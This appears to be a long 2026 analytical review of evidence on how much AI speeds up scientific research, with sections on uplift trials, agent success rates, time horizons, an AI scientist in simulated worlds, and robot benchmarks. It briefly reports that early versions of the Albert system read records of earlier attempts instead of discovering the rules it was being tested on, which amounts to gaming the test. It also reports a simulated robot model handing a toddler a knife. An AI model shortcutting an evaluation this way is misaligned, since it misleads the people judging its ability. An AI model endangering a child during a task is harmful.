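A newer experiment avoids the reluctance problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all tried to speed up the same program for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

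The difference between these two models from the same company is large, but it comes from a pilot with a single task and doesn't show how much either model helps compared with having no AI. The task also suits AI unusually well because anyone can measure how long a program takes to run, while a scientist choosing between two explanations of an odd result has no such score to improve.

Trials of this kind are difficult to run in any field. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run them. Companies may update a model halfway through a study, participants assigned to work without AI can easily open a chatbot, and some people are much better at using AI than others. One interviewee added that a trial measures how well people use a model now, while the more important question is often how well they would use it after a few years of practice.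 A precise figure for AI's effect on research is therefore unlikely any time soon, and any figure will probably describe a model that most users have already replaced.

### Do AI users publish more?

Publication records cover far more scientists than any trial, but those scientists were not randomly assigned to use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify from each paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. It classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total, as using AI.

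Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI could expect to lead their first project after 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for the others.

Most of this "AI" was nothing like a research assistant. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks designed for images. A geologist who trained a program to classify photographs of rocks would count as an AI user, but one who asked ChatGPT to improve her prose probably wouldn't, because her abstract would not mention it. The study is therefore better evidence about computational methods in general than about assistants.

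It is also hard to tell how much of the difference AI caused. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new methods, and well-funded laboratories can afford both more papers and more computing. In addition, Hao and colleagues could identify AI users only from papers that used AI, and people who publish a lot have more chances to write such a paper. Suppose half of all scientists publish two papers and half publish 20, and every paper has a 0.75 per cent chance of using AI. Scientists with at least one AI paper would then average about 18 papers and the rest about ten, even though AI had no effect on anyone's output.

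Hao and colleagues tried to allow for such differences by comparing scientists with similar early careers, and by looking separately at people who had published steadily for years. AI users still published more, and the team concluded, probably correctly, that AI contributed. But two people with similar early careers can still differ in ambition, or in how much money and data they later get, so "three times as many" is almost certainly too high an estimate of AI's effect on a typical scientist's output.

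The teams behind AI papers were also smaller, with an average of two junior scientists instead of 2.9. AI may have done work that junior scientists used to do, or computational research may need fewer people than lab research, whether or not it uses AI.

Evidence about language models themselves is more relevant. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) examined three collections of preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. It reports that researchers who adopted language models went on to post considerably more papers, even after the team excluded the main branches of AI research, which were growing quickly anyway. The increase ranged from 24 to 46 per cent, depending on the collection, among researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, and it was larger for other groups.

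That pattern suggests that help with English accounts for part of the increase, although names and addresses are a crude guide to anyone's first language. Such help benefits a chemist who used to spend weeks polishing a manuscript. But easier writing could also lead people to publish more papers without making more findings, and we can't distinguish this from faster research by counting preprints. As with the older methods, people who were about to have a productive year may have been more likely to start using a language model.

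(A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI in materials science is no use as evidence here. MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).)

### A narrower range of questions

Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. They used software to place each paper in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how far samples of papers spread out. The spread was 4.6 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The difference appeared in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields, and seemed to arise mainly because scientists use AI where there is already plenty of data.

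This suggests that science could become narrower if most scientists come to depend on tools that work best on well-studied problems. It doesn't show that science as a whole has already narrowed. AI papers were less than 1 per cent of the total, and the scientists who wrote them might have worked on popular, data-rich subjects anyway.

A majority of the scientists Codreanu and colleagues asked about today's tools said AI had given them more access to ideas from other disciplines and had made research agendas broader and more ambitious. But about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. A chemist might well read more physics than before and still choose the experiment most likely to produce a paper.

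### When testing is the slow step

Suppose a biology project takes 12 months, with three months of desk work (reading, planning, analysis and writing) and nine of experiments. If an assistant makes the desk work four times as fast, the project still takes 9.75 months. The same speed-up would shorten a project with nine months of desk work and three of testing from 12 months to 5.25.

In a survey of scientists by Codreanu and colleagues, 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years, and about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

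A growing backlog may not mean progress. Codreanu told Gamble that the team hadn't examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering. If AI mainly adds weak ideas, scientists spend time sorting through the backlog and gain little from it.

Scientists also use AI most for work that is rarely the slowest part of an experiment. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. A message count doesn't measure time saved, and people who enrol in such a plan are probably keener on AI than their colleagues. But if AI mostly helps with reading and writing, scientists could save many hours without finishing their experiments much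 sooner.

In OpenAI's survey, 98 per cent of the scientists who responded expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They may be right even where experiments remain slow, because an assistant can help a laboratory choose better experiments. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and one in ten works. Having twice as many ideas to choose from won't help if the new ones are no better and the laboratory picks at random. But if an assistant helps it pick ideas of which one in five works, it will make twice as many discoveries from the same number of experiments.

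Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives a promising example. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates himself, and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of Peltz's choices helped in tests on human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's did. With so few drugs, luck could easily explain the result. If exactly two of the five drugs worked, three picked at random would include both 30 per cent of the time. Google DeepMind also chose which example to publish.

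A second case shows how much time a good choice of hypothesis might save. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads resistance to antibiotics. Before they published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked the correct one first. If Co-Scientist had existed when the project began, the team could have tested that idea at the start, though they would still have had to do the experiments that showed it was true.

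Automated laboratories could shorten the experiments too, but so far they suit only some kinds of work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that certain chemistry experiments can mostly be automated, but that work with animals is much harder to automate. Google DeepMind adds that such laboratories are expensive, and that cells need time to grow whether people or machines tend them.

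Fields whose tests run on computers have less of this problem. Mathematicians can check some proofs with software, and AI researchers can often test an idea by training a model, although they may have to wait for enough computing power. If slow physical tests hold other fields back, AI should be one of the first fields where a good assistant speeds up the whole research process.

Some evidence suggests that they do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of research at Anthropic that METR conducted in 2026, using internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

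The size of the effect is very uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, if testing is the main constraint in other fields, one would expect faster progress in AI research. An assistant that only works on a computer could then transform some fields well before AGI but help laboratory sciences much less.

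## Can today's systems carry out research under direction, or alone?

Today's AI systems can do a lot of research under direction, at least in AI, where most of the evidence comes from. They do much worse when nobody has told them what a good result would look like, though they are improving quickly.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that the company would have AI systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI researchers by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an AI research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

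A system like that is a research assistant in one field. OpenAI's evidence comes only from its own research organisation, so it doesn't show that the intern would be as useful to a chemist. The definition also includes no success rate, so a system "can" carry out multi-day tasks whether it finishes one in ten or nine in ten, though people would use those two systems differently.

Most of the evidence is about how much OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, as Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI adds up the hours that agents run, including agents started by other agents, and divides by eight. If a researcher sets four agents to look for the same bug and leaves them running for six hours, she has added three agent-workdays,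 even if none of them finds it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, mistakenly described the figure as more than three days of research output per human day.

Spending figures have the same weakness, because a switch to a more expensive model would raise them even if the agents accomplished nothing more. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

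A decline in requests for help is better evidence, because researchers would soon go back to their colleagues if the agents' answers didn't work. During 2026, OpenAI's researchers posted less in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and one team stopped holding its sessions for helping people fix their experiments. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

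The company also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 per cent, though respondents were guessing about a hypothetical trade. If they meant losing those colleagues for the same three months, and if output is proportional to headcount, then six people with agents would do as much as ten without, a gain of about 67 per cent per person. That would be a big improvement, but far less than 3.1 agent-workdays might suggest.

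### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI also looked at whether agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. OpenAI discusses only tasks of up to about a day, although its definition includes tasks of several days.

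In November the company published an update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI gives its estimates of how often agents succeeded without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed, so some of this rise may come from better choices about what to delegate. Suppose that agents finish 60 per cent of routine tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If routine tasks grow from a quarter of the total to three quarters, the overall success rate rises from 22.5 to 47.5 per cent, even though the agents are no better. OpenAI found almost exactly this rise for two-to-four-hour tasks.

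Delegation probably does not explain the whole rise. Models improved a lot on outside tests over the same months, and OpenAI had reported in September that researchers were handing over more high-level work, which would tend to lower the success rate. Still, these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the agents themselves.

Agents' performance also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A researcher could reasonably let an agent watch a training run overnight but should expect to redo most of its complex inference code.

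The tasks whose outcomes the classifier could determine may not be typical either. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include much of the work that requires judgement. If an agent recommends dropping a line of research, for example, there may never be a clear outcome to record.

### Who has the ideas?

OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning made up a minimal part of its agents' output. To measure this, it sorted the output using a list of tasks from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. The list covers more than 60 tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings.

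This finding is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens. An agent might write 50,000 tokens of code to run an experiment and only 20 to recommend abandoning the project, yet the recommendation could matter more. Counting tokens would also make planning look unimportant in human research.

The interviews that OpenAI reported in November are more useful. According to The Rundown AI, staff complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

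These accounts suggest that people still come up with most of the important ideas at OpenAI, but this was already changing within a single generation of models. Interviews can't show how much an agent's suggestion contributed, because a researcher who has discussed an idea with an agent for an hour may not remember which of them thought of it.

### Is OpenAI a fair judge of its own intern?

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the assessment, and that nobody outside the company can check the work. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the figures false, and OpenAI volunteered several that weaken its case, including the intervention rate. Still, OpenAI's definition didn't include a success rate, so the company could decide for itself when it had reached the goal, and it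 had a public deadline to meet.

Other insiders have similar impressions. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown is well placed to compare them, but he is not neutral. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 per cent of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI points out that Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure.

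OpenAI seems to have a research intern by its own definition, because that definition is easy to meet. The agents do well-defined work under human direction, and a fair proportion of it succeeds. It is less clear whether they are as good as a human intern. A human intern would probably write code much more slowly, but would learn the laboratory's habits over a summer and might need less correction by the end.

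OpenAI's next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Kahn, it would choose what to investigate and need less human help to run its experiments, but OpenAI expects it to work under human supervision. If people still decide which of its questions to pursue, even the 2028 system could fall short of being an independent researcher.

### Time horizons

Outside tests avoid the problem of a company grading itself. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates the difficulty of each by how long skilled people need for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In the simplest version of the statistics, the chance that a model completes a task is

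1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the model's time horizon, and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the best public models reached a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model with a 27-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours. If halving a task's length doubles the odds of success, the model completes 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours and 90 per cent of those that take three. Dependable results therefore require much shorter tasks than the 27-hour figure suggests.

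The best time horizon was only about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. At that rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 590 hours, or nearly 15 weeks of full-time work, by March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. If horizons doubled every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, it would grow to about 130 hours, or just over three weeks.

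The growth rate is more certain than the length of any one horizon. In January, METR (2026) disclosed that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of such uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

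Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem by re-analysing the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR's method assumes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the older progress less impressive, but it matters much less for today's best models, whose time horizons passed 30 minutes some time ago.

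### Why the same agents manage less at work

OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so their time horizon on the company's own work is probably about three hours. METR's highest figure is nine times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at an 80 per cent success rate, with horizons on METR's scale 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the METR-scale horizons from an index of the models' general capabilities, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But errors in the human completion times could hardly explain the whole gap.

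A better explanation is that test tasks differ from real work. A test task has to include everything needed to complete it, so that people and models can attempt it under the same conditions. Real work often depends on things nobody wrote down, such as which of three copies of a dataset is correct. A new employee would ask a colleague, but an agent may pick one without asking.

The two measures also differ in whose time they count. A researcher who has worked on a piece of software for years might finish in two hours what would take a capable outsider two days. If METR's times come from people new to the material and OpenAI's estimates assume people who know it well, a "two-hour" task at OpenAI could be much harder than a two-hour task in METR's test. Familiarity with the code gave the programmers in METR's 2025 trial a similar advantage over their AI tools.

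OpenAI's figure may also slightly understate how well the agents work alone. A researcher might change her mind and interrupt an agent that was doing well, and the task would no longer count as unassisted.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. The time horizons on the graph seem to be a poor guide to how long an agent can work unattended in a real organisation, even on software. They are a better guide to progress, since success rates also rose on OpenAI's internal tasks.

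### When experts judge the result

METR measures time horizons on tasks with checkable answers. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that an expert has to judge. They gave the agents two questions from research that hadn't been published yet, so the models couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results.

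Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. Agents that produced acceptable research half the time would still fail both times a quarter of the time. The judges might also have been too harsh on an approach that differed from their own. But they had thought about these questions for longer than almost anyone, so they were likely to notice flaws that a general reviewer would miss.

METR's staff were similarly unimpressed when they asked models to design new tests of AI, and considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a good test is closer to choosing a research question than most benchmark tasks are, because the designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring and foresee how a model might score well without having it.

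METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people, which is bad news for anyone who wants their help with conceptual research on AI alignment. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving even on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may not last.

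### An AI scientist in an invented world

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, reports a test of an AI system working without supervision. ARIA built the system, called Albert, and put it in five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had around five rules that don't hold on Earth, so Albert couldn't just recall them and had to discover them using three to six simulated instruments.

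Albert divides the work among several agents. An "explorer" makes initial observations, and a "theorist" then proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them. A "director" chooses what to test next, and a "technician" carries out the experiment. The theorist, director and technician repeat these steps until the director judges the theory complete or 24 hours have passed. When the records get too long, a "chronicler" condenses them.

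Running on GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in chemistry and all but one of the causal relationships. Running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal relationship but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither version found more than three of the five rules in each of ecology, physics and genetics, so Albert found at most about 18 of the 25 rules with GPT-5.5. ARIA published these results in June, and the strongest models are considerably better now.

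The scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. A model that fully solves a world on 30 per cent of its attempts has about a 66 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three. ARIA also didn't deduct marks for false rules, so a theory with five true rules and 20 false ones would have received full marks. A scientist would find such a theory almost useless, because she would have to test all 25 rules.

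ARIA ran another experiment in which Albert had to combine 40 base compounds into the best possible material, paying for each test. Letting Albert write its own programs, or remember good strategies from earlier runs, helped surprisingly little. In some runs a program improved the search, but in others Albert got stuck debugging it.

When early versions of Albert could see records of previous attempts, they sometimes read those instead of rediscovering the rules, so ARIA had to cut off their access. Reading old records is a sensible way to find the rules, but it ruins a test of whether the agent can discover them. This problem would matter in a real laboratory too, because an agent working alone has to understand what an experiment is for, as well as how to complete it.

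Albert's successes show that an AI system can go through the whole cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revision without help. But ARIA had already decided what there was to discover and provided instruments that could reveal it. Real scientists often don't know whether a rule exists or whether their instruments could detect it.

### Why the results differ

| Test | Who chose the question | How to tell whether the AI succeeded | Who ran the experiments | Result |
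|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tasks | OpenAI's researchers | An AI classifier's verdict | The agents | 46% of 2–4 hour tasks finished without help |
| METR's time horizons | METR | Checkable answers | The model, where a task needed any | Up to half of 27-hour tasks completed |
| Kirgis and colleagues' case studies | The original researchers | The original researchers' judgement | The agents | Neither result accepted |
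| ARIA's simulated worlds | ARIA | Number of hidden rules found | Albert, with simulated instruments | All the rules in some worlds, at most three of five in others |

The models generally do best when somebody has defined the task precisely and the answer is easy to check. Epoch AI found the same pattern in the pace of progress. The three measures on which progress had accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

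An agent's rating also depends on whether a person or a program judges its work. A program checks only what its programmer anticipated, while an expert can object that the agent answered a slightly different question, or that a more ordinary explanation would produce the same data. Someone who relied only on automatically scored tests would therefore overestimate how often an agent's research is ready to publish.

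An agent that chooses a good experiment can still set it up incorrectly and then draw a sensible conclusion from meaningless data. Albert faced little of this risk because its instruments were simulated and ready to use, while the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to do all the engineering themselves.

### What an independent researcher needs

Being able to work on a well-defined problem for a long time separates an independent researcher from an assistant less clearly than it did a year ago. The same may be true of choosing the next experiment, which Albert did by itself, though only in simulated worlds. Three other abilities still separate the two.

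One part of research is finding a question worth asking. There is little evidence on whether today's systems can do this, mainly because nearly every test supplies the question. The most direct evidence is METR's failed attempt to get useful new tests from models, and OpenAI's researchers still set their own priorities. Codex's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that models may be better at finding questions when they work closely with people who know the field.

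Today's systems also struggle to complete messy work without help. At OpenAI, agents finished only 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, and real research projects last for months. This weakness matters less for an assistant, because someone is there to redirect it.

The third, and probably the most important, is recognising when its own work isn't good enough. Suppose an agent tries 100 ideas, of which five are good. It recognises all five but also mistakes one in ten of the bad ideas for a success. It will report 14 or 15 successes, and only about a third of them will be real. If it then builds a second study on one of these results, and a third on the second, with the same odds each time, the chance that all three are sound is about 4 per cent.

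A scientist can prevent most of this by checking each result before the next study begins, so the same agent could be a very good assistant but do poor research on its own.

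## What does the full human range add, and how far off is it?

A system could be an excellent research assistant without being able to do physical lab work, such as washing glassware. It could also lack the practical know-how that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down, and it could forget what its user taught it the day before.

The gap between the assistant and AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Nearly all definitions include learning, including those of Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues, but only some include physical skill.

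### Robots on a production line

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. At two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots running the model picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in designated containers. A second model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026).

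A working production line is a harder test than a demonstration in the developer's own laboratory. But according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company hasn't disclosed the number of trials, how long the task took or how fast the line was running. If the 96 per cent success rate came from 25 attempts, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80 per cent to nearly 100. The figure could also refer to either single brackets or complete sets. If it refers to single brackets, and errors are independent, a robot would get about two thirds of ten-bracket sets entirely right.

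Even a reliable 96 per cent would be weak evidence of how well a robot would do in an ordinary workshop, because skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at another. Google DeepMind's previous model, from July, succeeded 92 per cent of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 per cent of the time at screwing one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It managed a task with a dustpan 32 per cent of the time. Gasgoo reports that success rates rose by 30 to 100 per cent with the new model. If those increases are relative to the old rates, even a doubling would bring the dustpan task to only 64 per cent.

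### A language model in a simulated body

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which each model controls a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model practises each of ten tasks five times and keeps only the files it has written, such as notes and code. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details such as shelf height. Leaving a box on the wrong shelf earns partial credit at most.

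GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 full successes in 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra fully succeeded on every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model also walked to its goal on every attempt. If all those walks counted as full successes, these four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61, and it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six.

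No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts, all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack. An abacus was easier for them than a shirt, as Moravec's paradox would predict. Cloth changes shape when a robot grips it, which probably makes it much harder to handle than a bead that slides along a wire.

Because the scenes change, this is a better test of adaptability than the production line. However, the models had practised the same kinds of task, and a simulator only approximates how real objects slip, bend and spill. Mistakes in a simulator also have no lasting effects, because the model can start its next attempt without anyone cleaning up.

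A robot's performance also depends on the software between the model and the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained. A robot's score therefore measures the whole system, not just the language model.

Good judgement in text doesn't necessarily carry over to a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written questions and then as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed the situations to provoke failures, so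 this isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in a home. Still, testing an assistant only in text shows rather little about how safe it would be when controlling a robot.

### Unfamiliar kitchens

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* that people who own a home robot will inevitably ask it to do things that nobody trained or tested it on. The non-roboticists in their study wanted both the results of earlier tests and the robot's own estimate of how well it would do at the new task. A robot that could estimate this accurately would be much more useful, for the same reason that a well-calibrated assistant is.

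The best 2026 evidence on unfamiliar settings is incomplete. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a real humanoid robot, guided by GPT Astra, in a kitchen it had never seen. The robot explored the room, and Astra built a three-dimensional model of it from the recordings. The robot then gathered bags of coffee, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine from a drawer that was out of view. It needed no training in that kitchen, but it relied on ready-made skills for walking, picking things up, putting them down and opening drawers. The demonstration is impressive, but the paper gives no success rate, so the robot may have failed many times before it succeeded on camera.

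*RoboCasa365* (2026), by contrast, provides success rates for 365 everyday tasks, but in 2,500 simulated kitchens rather than real ones. Its hardest set combines familiar skills into tasks that were absent from the robot's training. *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) reports 71.3 per cent success on that set, compared with 40.1 per cent for the best rival system. An older robot model called π0 scored 1.1 per cent. So robots are becoming much better at recombining skills they already have, at least in simulation, but these results don't show that they can do tasks that require an entirely new skill.

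Less encouragingly, Stanford University's AI Index found that robots failed at roughly 88 per cent of household tasks, as Ticong (2026) reported in April in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. That figure is already old for this field, because nine of the ten highest-ranked systems in one robot index came out between late August and late November.

### How fast are robots improving?

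That index comes from Playground, a company that evaluates robot models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on a benchmark with real robots, the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use, mostly because of failed attempts. A single attempt takes roughly three minutes and costs about $12.

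Playground measures progress by the odds that the leading system outscores π0, the best system in October 2024. These odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. If the recent pace continued for a year, the leading system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks, compared with about a quarter at the older pace. Systems have also improved at precision tasks, which involve the sort of skill a robot would need to assemble the model car in some forecasting questions.

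The faster trend depends heavily on Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which raised the odds about fivefold within eight days. Two models are too few to establish a new rate of progress. Playground suggests that the companies have started training their models specifically to control robots, because these two do much better than their coding ability would predict. If so, part of the jump could be a one-off gain from working on a neglected skill. It could also mark the start of a period in which companies invest far more in robots.

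Some physical tasks have already proved easier for robots than experts expected. A roboticist who designed a set of everyday challenges for humanoids admitted in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Robots inserted keys and spread peanut butter without any sense of force. This counts against Kuindersma's worry that video leaves out too much of what a robot needs. But to teach each task, a person had to steer the robot through it hundreds of times, which would be impractical for every job in a house.

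In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the same path as language models, learning first from a huge collection of human demonstrations and then from practice in simulation. That is plausible, although the practice will help only to the extent that the simulators are realistic.

Robots' tasks are also still short. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented jobs lasting several minutes as an advance, whereas language models can complete some software tasks that take people more than a day. Parada also said the robots needed more speed and precision to match human dexterity.

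Past forecasts are a reason for caution. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote an analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Robots are far more capable now than they were then, so those failed forecasts don't show that current ones are wrong. It seems quite possible that within two or three years a robot will be able to do most simple chores in an unfamiliar kitchen. A robot that parents could safely leave alone with a toddler will probably take longer, because it would have to be right almost every time.

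### Know-how that people rarely write down

An experienced technician often knows that an experiment is going wrong before she can say how. A language model that learned about the work from papers may therefore give poor help to someone doing it for the first time.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a 2025 trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half were randomly assigned to use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. All participants worked alone on a series of biology tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and nobody taught them how to do the work.

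Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main workflow (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with AI having cut the chance of finishing by about three quarters or having made it more than two and a half times as high.

How far participants got is more informative. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, people with AI were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though it's also possible that AI gives no benefit. AI seems to have helped people get started and make more progress, but most of them still failed at the hardest parts.

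Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. One likely reason is that video can show movements that are hard to describe in writing. The group with AI thought it was less useful in week eight than in week two, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

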